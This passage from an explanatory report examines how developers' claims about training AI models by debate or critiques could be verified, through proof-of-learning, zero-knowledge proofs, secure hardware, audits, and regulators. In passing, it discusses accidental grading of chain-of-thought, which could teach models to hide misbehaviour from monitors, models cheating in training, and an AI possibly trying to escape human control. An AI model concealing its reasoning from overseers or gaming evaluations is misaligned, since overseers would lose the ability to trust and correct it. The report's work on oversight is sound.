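- the reward code, which turns those votes into 0.25 and 0.75 and subtracts any penalties
- the update that used these rewards, with the weights before and after it

The updates also have to form an unbroken chain that ends at the released weights. Otherwise, the developer could show a checker a genuine debate run that produced some other model.

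*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed an early format for such records. It contains the checkpoints, a list of the training examples that led to each one, signatures that identify those examples, and settings such as the optimiser. This documents the model's updates but not how the examples were produced. For debate, a checker also needs to know how the examples and their rewards were generated.

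### Hashes and commitments

A full record would be enormous and would contain trade secrets, so the developer might publish only a hash of it, which is a short string of characters computed from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single vote in the record gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that matches a given hash, so publishing the hash commits the developer to the file without revealing it. If the developer later shows the file to a checker, the checker can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

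An outsider could easily identify a single vote by hashing "yes" and "no" and seeing which hash matches, so the developer adds a long random string to the vote before hashing it.

The developer can also use a Merkle tree to reveal one debate without revealing the rest. The developer hashes every debate, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. With about a million debates, the tree has 20 levels, so the developer can show that a debate belongs to the record by revealing it and 20 hashes.

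A commitment proves only that the record has not changed since the developer published its hash. A developer could still fabricate the record of a debate and publish its hash, so a checker also needs a way to test whether the recorded computation took place.

### How many segments to check

The most direct test is to repeat the computation. The developer saves checkpoints during training, and the checker starts from one of them, repeats the recorded updates and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Repeating every segment between checkpoints would take as much computation as the original training, so the checker picks some at random.

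If 1% of the segments are false, each random choice misses them with probability 0.99. The chance that 300 choices all miss is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the checker has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment, whether the run has 10,000 segments or 10 million.

| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
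| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

The calculation assumes that the record covers the whole run and that the developer cannot predict which segments the checker will choose. The checker must therefore choose them after the developer has committed to the record. The calculation also assumes that a check always exposes a false segment. If a check does so only half the time, and 1% of segments are false, 300 checks have a 78% chance of exposing at least one.

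Sampling works well for claims about what mostly happened, such as that debate supplied most of the reward. It is much weaker evidence that something never happened. If one segment in a run of 10,000 is false, checking 300 at random would find it only 3% of the time.

### How close is close enough?

An honest replay rarely gives exactly the same weights, because processors may add numbers in different orders and round them differently. Proof-of-Learning therefore allows a tolerance. As *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) writes the test, a segment passes if

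d(θ_next, g(θ, x)) ≤ ε.

Here θ is the starting checkpoint, x is the recorded data, and g(θ, x) is the result of repeating the training. The function d measures how far this result is from the recorded next checkpoint, θ_next, and ε is the tolerance. Honest developers can fail the check if ε is too small, while a large ε can allow cheating to go undetected.

Su and colleagues found that the tolerance leaves more room for manipulation when checkpoints are further apart. In their tests, a dishonest contractor tried to make a model give specific wrong answers while staying within the tolerance. With 2,000 updates between checkpoints, this worked every time on Qwen3-4B when the check measured the distance between weights.

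Their own system, OVIG, instead compares gradients, the changes that training calculates for each weight before applying them. It checks the whole spread of differences between the contractor's gradients and the checker's, because an average can hide a large change to a few weights. To set the tolerance, someone first runs honest training on several kinds of processor. The same manipulation never succeeded against OVIG.

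A committee of checkers repeats the segments, and OVIG relies on most of its members being honest. For a run of a million updates, Su and colleagues considered checking 25 of 500 segments. If five of the 500 were false, the committee would find at least one only about 23% of the time. OVIG makes up for this by requiring a deposit, about $493 in this example, which the contractor loses if a check fails. That might deter a contractor doing a small job, but deterring a company with a far more valuable model would take a much larger penalty.

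Repeating segments also gives the committee access to checkpoints and data. OVIG doesn't keep data private during a dispute, and *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that developers may be reluctant to reveal such material for commercial reasons.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses a different kind of evidence. A model temporarily fits the examples it has just trained on unusually well, so a checkpoint should show this effect for the data listed just before it in the training record. The developer also commits, before training, to a random seed, which determines the run's random choices. But a model can show the effect for every listed example and still have trained on others, and Liu and Sharma found in *Training Witnesses* (2026) that the method could not reliably detect such undeclared additions. The method is therefore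 better evidence that a model trained on a particular debate than that it trained on nothing else.

### A fingerprint of every update

Liu and Sharma's system records a small fingerprint of the weights before and after every update. It multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of directions, which gives a much smaller matrix, and hashes the result. The fingerprint after one update must match the fingerprint before the next, which makes it hard to substitute other weights in between. To leave the fingerprint unchanged, a substitution would have to alter many weights together, and a replay can catch such a change more easily.

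The system also replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random. If a developer falsified 300 updates, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of them would be replayed. Because the record includes hashes of the training data, a checker can ask whether a particular text was in the data.

The developer's own machines produce this evidence, so the system needs a part that the developer cannot control. Liu and Sharma use a program whose code is deliberately hard to read or alter, and they assume that the developer cannot forge its behaviour or modify it unnoticed. This is a strong assumption to make about a company with skilled engineers and complete control of its computers. Their security proof also allows for a cryptographic method instead, but they chose the program for speed.

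If the system were applied to debate, it could show that an update used a particular transcript with a reward of 0.25, but not that the judge's votes produced that reward. Liu and Sharma say their method works for any self-contained rule for updating weights, and they leave other kinds of work to future research. A version for debate would also have to cover how the transcript was written and judged.

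### Signed statements

A digital signature shows who made a statement. The developer signs a file with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists facts that a developer could sign and tie to the hash of a model file, including the versions of the data and code, the training settings, the type of processor, and a checksum of the training logs. A developer could add the judge's version and the reward code.

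A company can put a valid signature on a false account of its training. The signature is still useful, because the company cannot easily deny later that it made the statement, or claim that the statement was about another model.

A neutral organisation could sign instead. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues describe a platform that runs the training itself, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the record. A checker then has to trust the platform instead of the developer. To keep that trust, the platform doesn't let users run their own code. The prototype supports only classification and regression. Debate training would need custom software, which the platform's operators would have to vet first. A leading developer would also have to let an outside platform handle its most valuable model.

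### Receipts from secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area and sign a receipt for the result. The receipt can show that a certain program produced a certain output from a certain input (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*), but not that the input was true.

For debate, one receipt could show that a judge with a particular hash read a transcript and cast six of its eight votes for the critic. That receipt would be equally valid if a person had written the transcript, so the developer would need other receipts showing that the model wrote each turn, and the hashes of those turns would have to match the judge's input. Finally, the developer would need receipts linking the votes to the weight updates.

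Existing systems cover parts of this chain. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe AICert, which ties the settings, data and resulting weights of a fine-tuning run to a security chip, but only within a fixed software package. They also warn that researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract information from two of Intel's secure processor designs. A receipt is reliable only if the hardware's protection holds, and the checker also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

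*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that rival countries could trust. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that can see all the data going in and out. This processor could sign claims about the chip's work, including the training techniques used, without revealing the details. Opening the enclosure would erase the signing key. The design would be public so that anyone could inspect it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but several technical problems remain, and they expect early versions to compromise on security.

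### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data or weights. The developer turns the computation into a very large set of equations, then proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them while keeping those numbers secret. The checker doesn't have to repeat the computation or trust a chip manufacturer, but does have to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof.

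*zkDL* (2023) introduced the first such proof for training a deep neural network. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that would fail if the developer had swapped in a forbidden example, skipped an update or changed a setting. The proof reveals hashes and whether the developer followed its data policy, but not the training examples.

The main obstacle is the time and memory needed to produce the proof. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that *VeriLoRA* (2025) takes between 122 and 249 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself, even though the step trains only a small set of added weights. The proof has to account for every intermediate number, which takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total for one step of a 7-billion-weight model. This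 fits on one processor only because the system handles the layers one at a time.

Proving a judge's vote may be more practical. In *VRMaaS* (2026), Liao, Xi and colleagues prove that a particular reward model gave a particular score to a particular request. Each proof takes 49.8 to 206.1 seconds to produce and at most about 5 seconds to check. At that rate, a single prover would need 1.3 to 5.2 years to prove every vote in 100,000 debates with eight votes each. But the developer could commit to all the votes and prove a random sample of 300 in 4 to 17 hours.

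Two things complicate the proof. It begins after software has turned the text into numbers, so the checker has to confirm separately that those numbers represent the debate. And while a reward model gives its score in one pass, a judge that writes an assessment needs a proof covering every token. Xia and colleagues cite a system that proves 86 to 174 tokens a minute for models with fewer than 300 million weights, so a 500-word assessment would take roughly four to eight minutes. They also cite a blog post in which the company Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights, which would reduce the time to about 13 seconds.

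Liao and colleagues stress that their proof does not show that the reward model is good. If a judge approves every confident answer, it can have a valid proof for each wrong answer it approves.

A developer cannot prove how a human judge, or a judge run by another company, reached a verdict. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that zero-knowledge proofs are impossible in general for computations that rely on such outside answers, but become possible if the outside source signs each answer. Human judges would therefore need to sign their votes for a debate record to be proved this way.

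*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids most of the computation needed to follow a training run by proving a property of the finished checkpoint, such as how well it does on texts that an auditor chooses. Xia and colleagues report that the computation required does not depend on the number of training steps. But such a proof does not show whether the developer used debate or another method that reaches the same score.

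### A design for very large runs

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose a method that needs less computation. During training, the developer commits to intermediate results by publishing their hashes. A checker later picks some of these results at random, and the developer proves only that those were calculated correctly. If 1% of the entries in a result were wrong, testing 4,605 entries at random would miss the error with a probability of about 10^−20. The method would check the rounded arithmetic that AI processors actually performed, which earlier proofs replaced with exact arithmetic on whole numbers.

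A developer that supplied every hash could invent a consistent record of a run that never happened, so the design adds a network device that hashes the data passing between computers. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which network devices also capture evidence, and checkers evaluate random samples of it on isolated computers.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a prototype is about three years away. The riskiest step is proving how a large language model calculates its gradients in the processors' own arithmetic, which nobody has yet done. Their design covers text prediction, but they list reinforcement learning as an open problem. They recommend starting with rewards that a program calculates, because a trained judge would need a verified record of its own training too, which makes debate one of the harder cases.

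The table compares the methods. A low cost often means that the checker has to trust someone more.

| Method | What a successful check supports | What the checker must trust | Extra cost | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Learning | The recorded updates lead approximately to the next checkpoint | The tolerance leaves little room for cheating | Stored checkpoints and repeated segments | Qwen3-4B, in tests by Su and colleagues |
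| Proof of training data | The model trained on the listed data | The developer added no other data | Low | Qwen3-4B, in the same tests |
| Training Witnesses | The declared data and rule produced the updates | A protected program on the developer's computers | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2.02 billion weights |
| OVIG | Gradients in the checked segments match an honest replay | Most of the committee, and the effect of the deposit | 14.3% more computing | Qwen3-4B, with 24.9 million weights in training for the cost estimate |
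| Signed record from AIBoMGen | The platform ran this job on these files | The platform | Negligible | Classification and regression tasks |
| Secure hardware | This program gave this output for this input | The chip's maker and its defences | Low for existing chips | AICert: fine-tuning in a fixed package |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | The step followed the declared calculation | Cryptography and the checking software | About 1,000 times the step itself | 13 billion weights, with a small added set in training |
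| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | This reward model gave this score | The same | 50 to 206 seconds per score | 8 billion weights |
| Design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Sampled calculations match the committed procedure | Cryptography and the network device | An estimated 2–10% of training cost | Not yet built |

### What self-play makes harder

Replay is simplest when everyone knows the data in advance. OVIG publishes the dataset, its order and the random seeds before training, so a checker can work out which examples belong to each update. In debate training, the developer can publish the questions beforehand but not the answers, because the model that writes the thousandth batch of answers depends on the 999 updates before it.

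The developer could instead commit to the procedure that creates the data, including the prompts, the judge, the reward code and a random seed for each answer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest this for reinforcement learning. A checker with the right checkpoint and seed could then, in principle, reproduce an answer.

A tiny rounding difference can change the text a model generates during training. The model chooses each token by comparing a random number with its probabilities. Suppose the model is solving a math problem, the random number is 0.50003, and the model picks the word "subtract" if that word's probability is higher. On the developer's processor the probability is 0.50001, so the model picks another word. On the checker's processor it is 0.50005, so the model picks "subtract". The two solutions may then diverge completely, with one ending in 31 and the other in 40. Allowing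 for small differences in gradients doesn't help when the two runs are training on different texts.

A checker could avoid this problem by using the saved checkpoint to test whether the model was likely to have written the recorded solution. This is weaker evidence, because a developer could generate many plausible solutions and record only those that support its claim.

Training can be made exactly repeatable, but this slows it down. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the extra time at 1.6–8.2% of training time for a 7-billion-weight model on eight processors, but with some ways of dividing a larger model between processors, communication speed would fall by more than half. Hardware also makes occasional random errors, perhaps 100 to 1,000 in a run the size of the one that produced Llama 3.1 405B. A test requiring exact agreement would therefore reject some segments of training that the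 developer had reported honestly.

OVIG's tolerance might also work less well for self-play than for ordinary fine-tuning. When Su and colleagues set the tolerance using one dataset and applied it to another, OVIG wrongly rejected up to 1.1% of honest segments. In self-play, the data change as the model learns, so a tolerance set early in the run could become unreliable later.

A system that checked only the weight updates would also miss most of the computing, including any debate used in training. In Olmo 3's largest reinforcement learning run, generating answers took about five sixths of the computing.

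When the same weights serve as both generator and critic, the checkpoint also doesn't show which role wrote a text, so a checker has to establish that from the prompts and rewards. If the reward code mistakenly gave the generator the critic's reward of 0.75, training would favour the wrong answer, 31, and a replay of the update would still match the record. In DeepMind's method, the checker would also need to know which turn the system had randomly chosen to train on and all the alternative versions of that turn, because the update depends on how their rewards compare.

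### Was it a debate?

Even if the record of a training run is complete and accurate, whether the run counts as debate depends on the definition. Suppose two runs each have a generator, a critic and a judge. In the first, a program that checks the final answer determines 95% of the reward, and the judge's verdict determines the other 5%. In the second, the critic agrees with every solution. Few people would say that the first model learned mainly from debate or that the second run involved much arguing. A developer and a checker would need to agree on a test beforehand, for instance that the verdict determines most of the reward and that the critic disputes a substantial share of wrong answers.

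Applying such a test could reveal trade secrets. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), zero-knowledge proofs of training usually hide the data and weights but not the procedure, because the checker needs to know what is being proved. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose keeping the detailed specification private and proving that it satisfies a public claim. This could let a developer prove that a judge's verdict set the reward without publishing the judge's prompts or word limits.

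Some questions, such as whether the critic really argued, are hard to express as an equation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a trusted AI system could read confidential records and release only its conclusion. It estimates that this could be feasible in one to four years, but notes that the AI would have to resist manipulation. That would be particularly hard with debate records, because they are full of text from models trained to persuade a judge. Human auditors could also classify a sample of the records.

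### Proving that a method was not used

A developer might instead want to prove that it did not use debate. An unbroken record from the random starting weights to the released model could show that no update came from a debate, provided the checker examined every update. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that a developer commit in advance to leaving out a whole phase, such as reinforcement learning, and that each proof during the run also enforce that commitment.

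Even then, the model could have been trained to imitate the answers of another model that learned by debate. The record of its own training would contain only ordinary fine-tuning on text. To rule this out, the checker would need to know where the text came from and what else the developer had trained, which would require accounting for all of the developer's computing.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into checking that declared work is what the developer says it is and checking that there is no undeclared work. Undeclared work could take place in a known data centre or on hidden chips. Sensors could measure a data centre's power use for comparison with what the declared work should need, and whistleblowers or intelligence agencies might reveal hidden sites. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get round the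 technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

Their proposals are also for work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and a debate run that fine-tunes an existing model could be much smaller and easier to miss. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a way for a data centre to keep answering users' requests, and keep its work confidential, while showing that it is not training a leading model. That could limit where a large debate run takes place, but it would not distinguish debate from other kinds of training in a data centre where training is allowed. To prove that it never used debate, a developer has to account for every chip it could have used, rather than open the record of one run as it would to prove that it did.

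## What can auditors and officials with inside access check?

A reviewer with access to a company's code and records could fairly easily confirm that the company trained a model with AI critiques, because a few well-documented examples would be enough. Confirming that the company never used debate is much harder, because the reviewer would have to account for every run that contributed to the model. No outside reviewer appears to have published either check for a leading model, although outsiders have reviewed other facts about training at OpenAI and Anthropic.

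### The records inside a company

Each kind of record answers a different part of the question and has its own blind spot.

| Record | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code | How the system turns an answer into a number | Whether anyone switched a given option on |
| Environment code | What each model could read and do, such as whether one copy saw another's argument | The same |
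| Run configuration | The starting checkpoint, judge, prompts and reward settings for one run | Changes that staff made by hand during the run |
| Logs | The answers, critiques and scores that the run produced | Anything the company deleted or never saved |
| Checkpoints | Which runs led to the released weights | Where the training text came from |
| Computing accounts | Which jobs ran, on how many chips and for how long | What a job did |
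| Staff interviews | What unclear names mean, and which experiments the team abandoned | Errors that the staff don't know about |

### Critiques, but never debate

If a developer says, "We trained this model with AI critiques but never by debate," the reviewer and the developer first have to agree on what counts as debate and whether the claim also covers any model whose answers this one learned to imitate.

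The reviewer could check the claim about critiques in four steps:

1. Hash the released weights, find the matching checkpoint, and trace it back through the runs that produced it.
2. Find a run among these whose configuration calls a critic model.
3. Pick logged critiques at random and follow each one into the training. For the Marie Curie biography, the critique about Pierre's death should appear in the text that the judge read before scoring, or the corrected biography should appear in the fine-tuning data.
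4. Run the reward code again on some of these examples and compare the scores.

If all four steps succeed, little doubt remains. The easiest mistake would be to confuse text written for monitoring with text used in training. For example, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 search training episodes for cheating, and written assessments from such a search could look just like critiques in a log. The third step distinguishes the two, although it doesn't show how much the critiques contributed.

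The claim about debate needs a wider search:

1. List every run between the random starting weights and the released model, along with any other models that supplied training text.
2. Search the reward code for rules that score a model according to a verdict on its argument with another model. The reviewer should look for what the code does, because a team might call debate "adversarial grading".
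3. Compare the listed runs with the computing accounts.
4. Search the logs for prompts that assign opposing roles, and read a random sample from every run.
5. Interview the people who ran the training separately, and ask which sources of reward they tried before mentioning debate.

The third step matters most if the developer might be hiding something. Suppose the accounts show 10 million chip-hours of post-training and the listed runs used 9.8 million. The remaining 200,000 hours might all be failed jobs, but they could also include a small debate run. The reviewer could still miss an unrecorded run on rented computers, or training text bought from a supplier whose model had learned by debate.

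If the search finds no debate and the runs examined account for nearly all the computing, the reviewer can be confident that debate was not a large part of the training, but not that it was never used. A more defensible finding would be that the reviewer examined runs covering 98% of the post-training computing and found no debate in them.

### Reasoning text that reached the reward

OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed errors that show why a reviewer shouldn't rely on interviews. OpenAI aims not to grade its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, during reinforcement learning. Grading this text could teach a model to keep signs of misbehaviour out of it. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning in some runs. *AI News* reports that the affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, and that OpenAI fixed the reward code, expanded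 its automated detection and asked three outside organisations to review its analysis.

In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a reviewer for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes receiving an early draft of OpenAI's post, discussing it in detail and getting changes that addressed the most important criticisms. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less revealing, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. An outsider who reviews a draft can find weak arguments, but needs the code or logs to find an error that the company has missed.

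Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts an error that affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function. Redwood thanked Anthropic for reporting the problem, but argued that repeated incidents showed its processes were inadequate and that this one made the models' reasoning less trustworthy as evidence of their intentions.

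Before either company found its error, its staff could have sincerely told an interviewer that they did not grade reasoning. Inspecting the data would have been more reliable than interviewing staff. If 8% of episodes were affected and the errors were spread evenly, a reviewer who checked the exact text that reached the reward function in 50 random episodes would have had about a 98% chance of finding at least one affected episode.

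A developer is unlikely to run a debate by accident, because a debate needs two roles and a judge. A critique could more easily end up in a judge's prompt without anyone noticing, so a claim that a developer never used critiques would be especially easy to get wrong.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has published the most detailed account of work inside a developer. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews. METR also reviewed internal data on test scores, computing used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI.

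METR's list of what it saw, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning and the computing used for each. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can see part of the basis for this conclusion. METR estimated from Anthropic's combined index of test scores that progress was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

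Readers have to take the rest largely on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so another expert might have read it differently.

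Anthropic also dropped one planned check, of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities, midway and before METR had reached a conclusion. The search for hidden debate runs depends on similar accounts of computing use. If a developer withdrew them partway through, the reviewer could say little about a claim that the developer had never used debate in training.

METR's findings show that a leading developer will let outsiders see confidential data about reinforcement learning. They don't establish whether Anthropic uses critiques or debate, because METR was measuring the speed of research.

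A reviewer can also learn a lot by comparing what a company writes privately with what it publishes. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two but thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

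The same comparison could expose a misleading statement about critiques. If the public document says the company trained a model with critiques and the private one mentions a single small run, both are accurate, but the public one would mislead most readers.

### Levels of assurance

The word "audited" could describe anything from reading a draft to inspecting every run, so some researchers want auditors to state how thorough they were. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The Decoder reports that Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models, while Level 4 would be "treaty-grade". The paper treats Level 1 as a baseline and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute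 (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits.

The higher levels rely less on the developer's honesty. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem" in a conversation published by Lawfare. The name refers to the carmaker whose diesel engines detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. A developer could similarly give a reviewer a tidy set of configurations that omits the run that matters. After reviewing an Anthropic report in 2025, METR acknowledged that its own methods at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic had supplied its drafts in both redacted and unredacted form.

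A Level 1 audit might be enough to confirm that an honest developer used critiques, if the developer also provided a few records from the training run. Ruling out that a dishonest developer used debate would probably take an audit close to Level 4. Brundage also wants auditors to examine whole organisations instead of single models, which would help because one model's records may not cover the other models it learned from.

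In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that people are discussing audits before the science can support them. Cotra writes that companies rarely make structured safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A claim about training methods is easier to audit, since auditors can check it against the records once they and the company have agreed on definitions.

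### Who chooses the auditor?

The developer usually decides whom to admit and what they can see. Gyges (2026) flatly answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw.

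A similar concern arose in METR's assessment of Anthropic because one team member had discussed a job with the company and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. METR took no payment from Anthropic other than free use of the company's models for the project.

METR's record of public disagreement is a better defence than its disclosures. METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample and poorly framed questions. This shows that METR is willing to criticise the company, but the objection about authority remains. METR concedes that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

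In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR stronger terms than those for the assessment of research speed, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

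The new arrangement could cover training methods. Gyges quotes a September promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that embedded evaluators would help assess "training pipelines and processes". But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists training information among the things the company cannot share publicly because they are commercially sensitive. METR might therefore learn which models had judged Claude's answers but not be free to publish this. Its report would be much more useful if Anthropic and METR agreed beforehand that METR could say whether debate was used, even if the judge's prompts stayed secret.

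Anthropic argues that this kind of access lets evaluators examine evidence too sensitive to publish and give the public a reasoned conclusion. Cotra replies that nobody can develop safety standards from judgments that outsiders cannot inspect. How serious this problem is depends on what the redactions cover. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, for example, Sato said that METR had redacted details of an "assurance checklist", but that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. At Anthropic, by contrast, the redactions covered most of the evidence METR relied on.

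A second auditor would partly check the first auditor's work. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. But a company with several auditors could still prevent any of them from seeing the whole training run by giving each a different part of the evidence.

### What officials can demand

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, includes a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. According to Reuters, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and the pledge doesn't by itself entitle auditors to read reward code. Its usefulness for answering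 questions about training will depend on those standards and on the contracts the companies sign.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to hand over documents. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The reported topics don't include training methods, though an explanation of how a safeguard works could describe one.

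The FTC could also seek training records more directly, using its power to act against deceptive practices. If a company told customers that only human experts had judged its model's answers, and this influenced what they bought, investigators could ask for the reward code to check the claim. They would have less reason to ask if the company had said nothing about its methods. The public might not learn what investigators found, because the FTC generally keeps such material confidential during an investigation.

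Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model and request access to it, including its source code, when documents aren't enough to establish whether the developer has complied. Officials could use this power to check a developer's description of its training, but they would first need a reason to doubt that description.

### Employees as a source

An employee who worked on a training run may know that the official description leaves something out, and can tell a reviewer which files to request. But the law protects only some potential whistleblowers. California's SB 53 covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger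 resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. An engineer who maintains reward code might not be covered, and a company's false statement about its use of debate might not meet either condition for reporting.

The EU's whistleblower rules cover breaches of the AI Act, so an employee in Europe who knew that a developer had misdescribed its training to the AI Office would have a clearer case for protection. SB 53 does not list private auditors such as METR among those an employee can safely report to.

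This gap became a practical matter on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

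The public evidence doesn't establish which account is right. Both could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a genuine concern. The three researchers also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If that happened, auditors would learn less from interviews at OpenAI, whatever the reason for the dismissals, because staff would have to guess what they could safely say.

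Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, which partly addresses this problem. An auditor investigating a claim about training would need that permission in writing before the first interview, with a list of the topics and records it covers.
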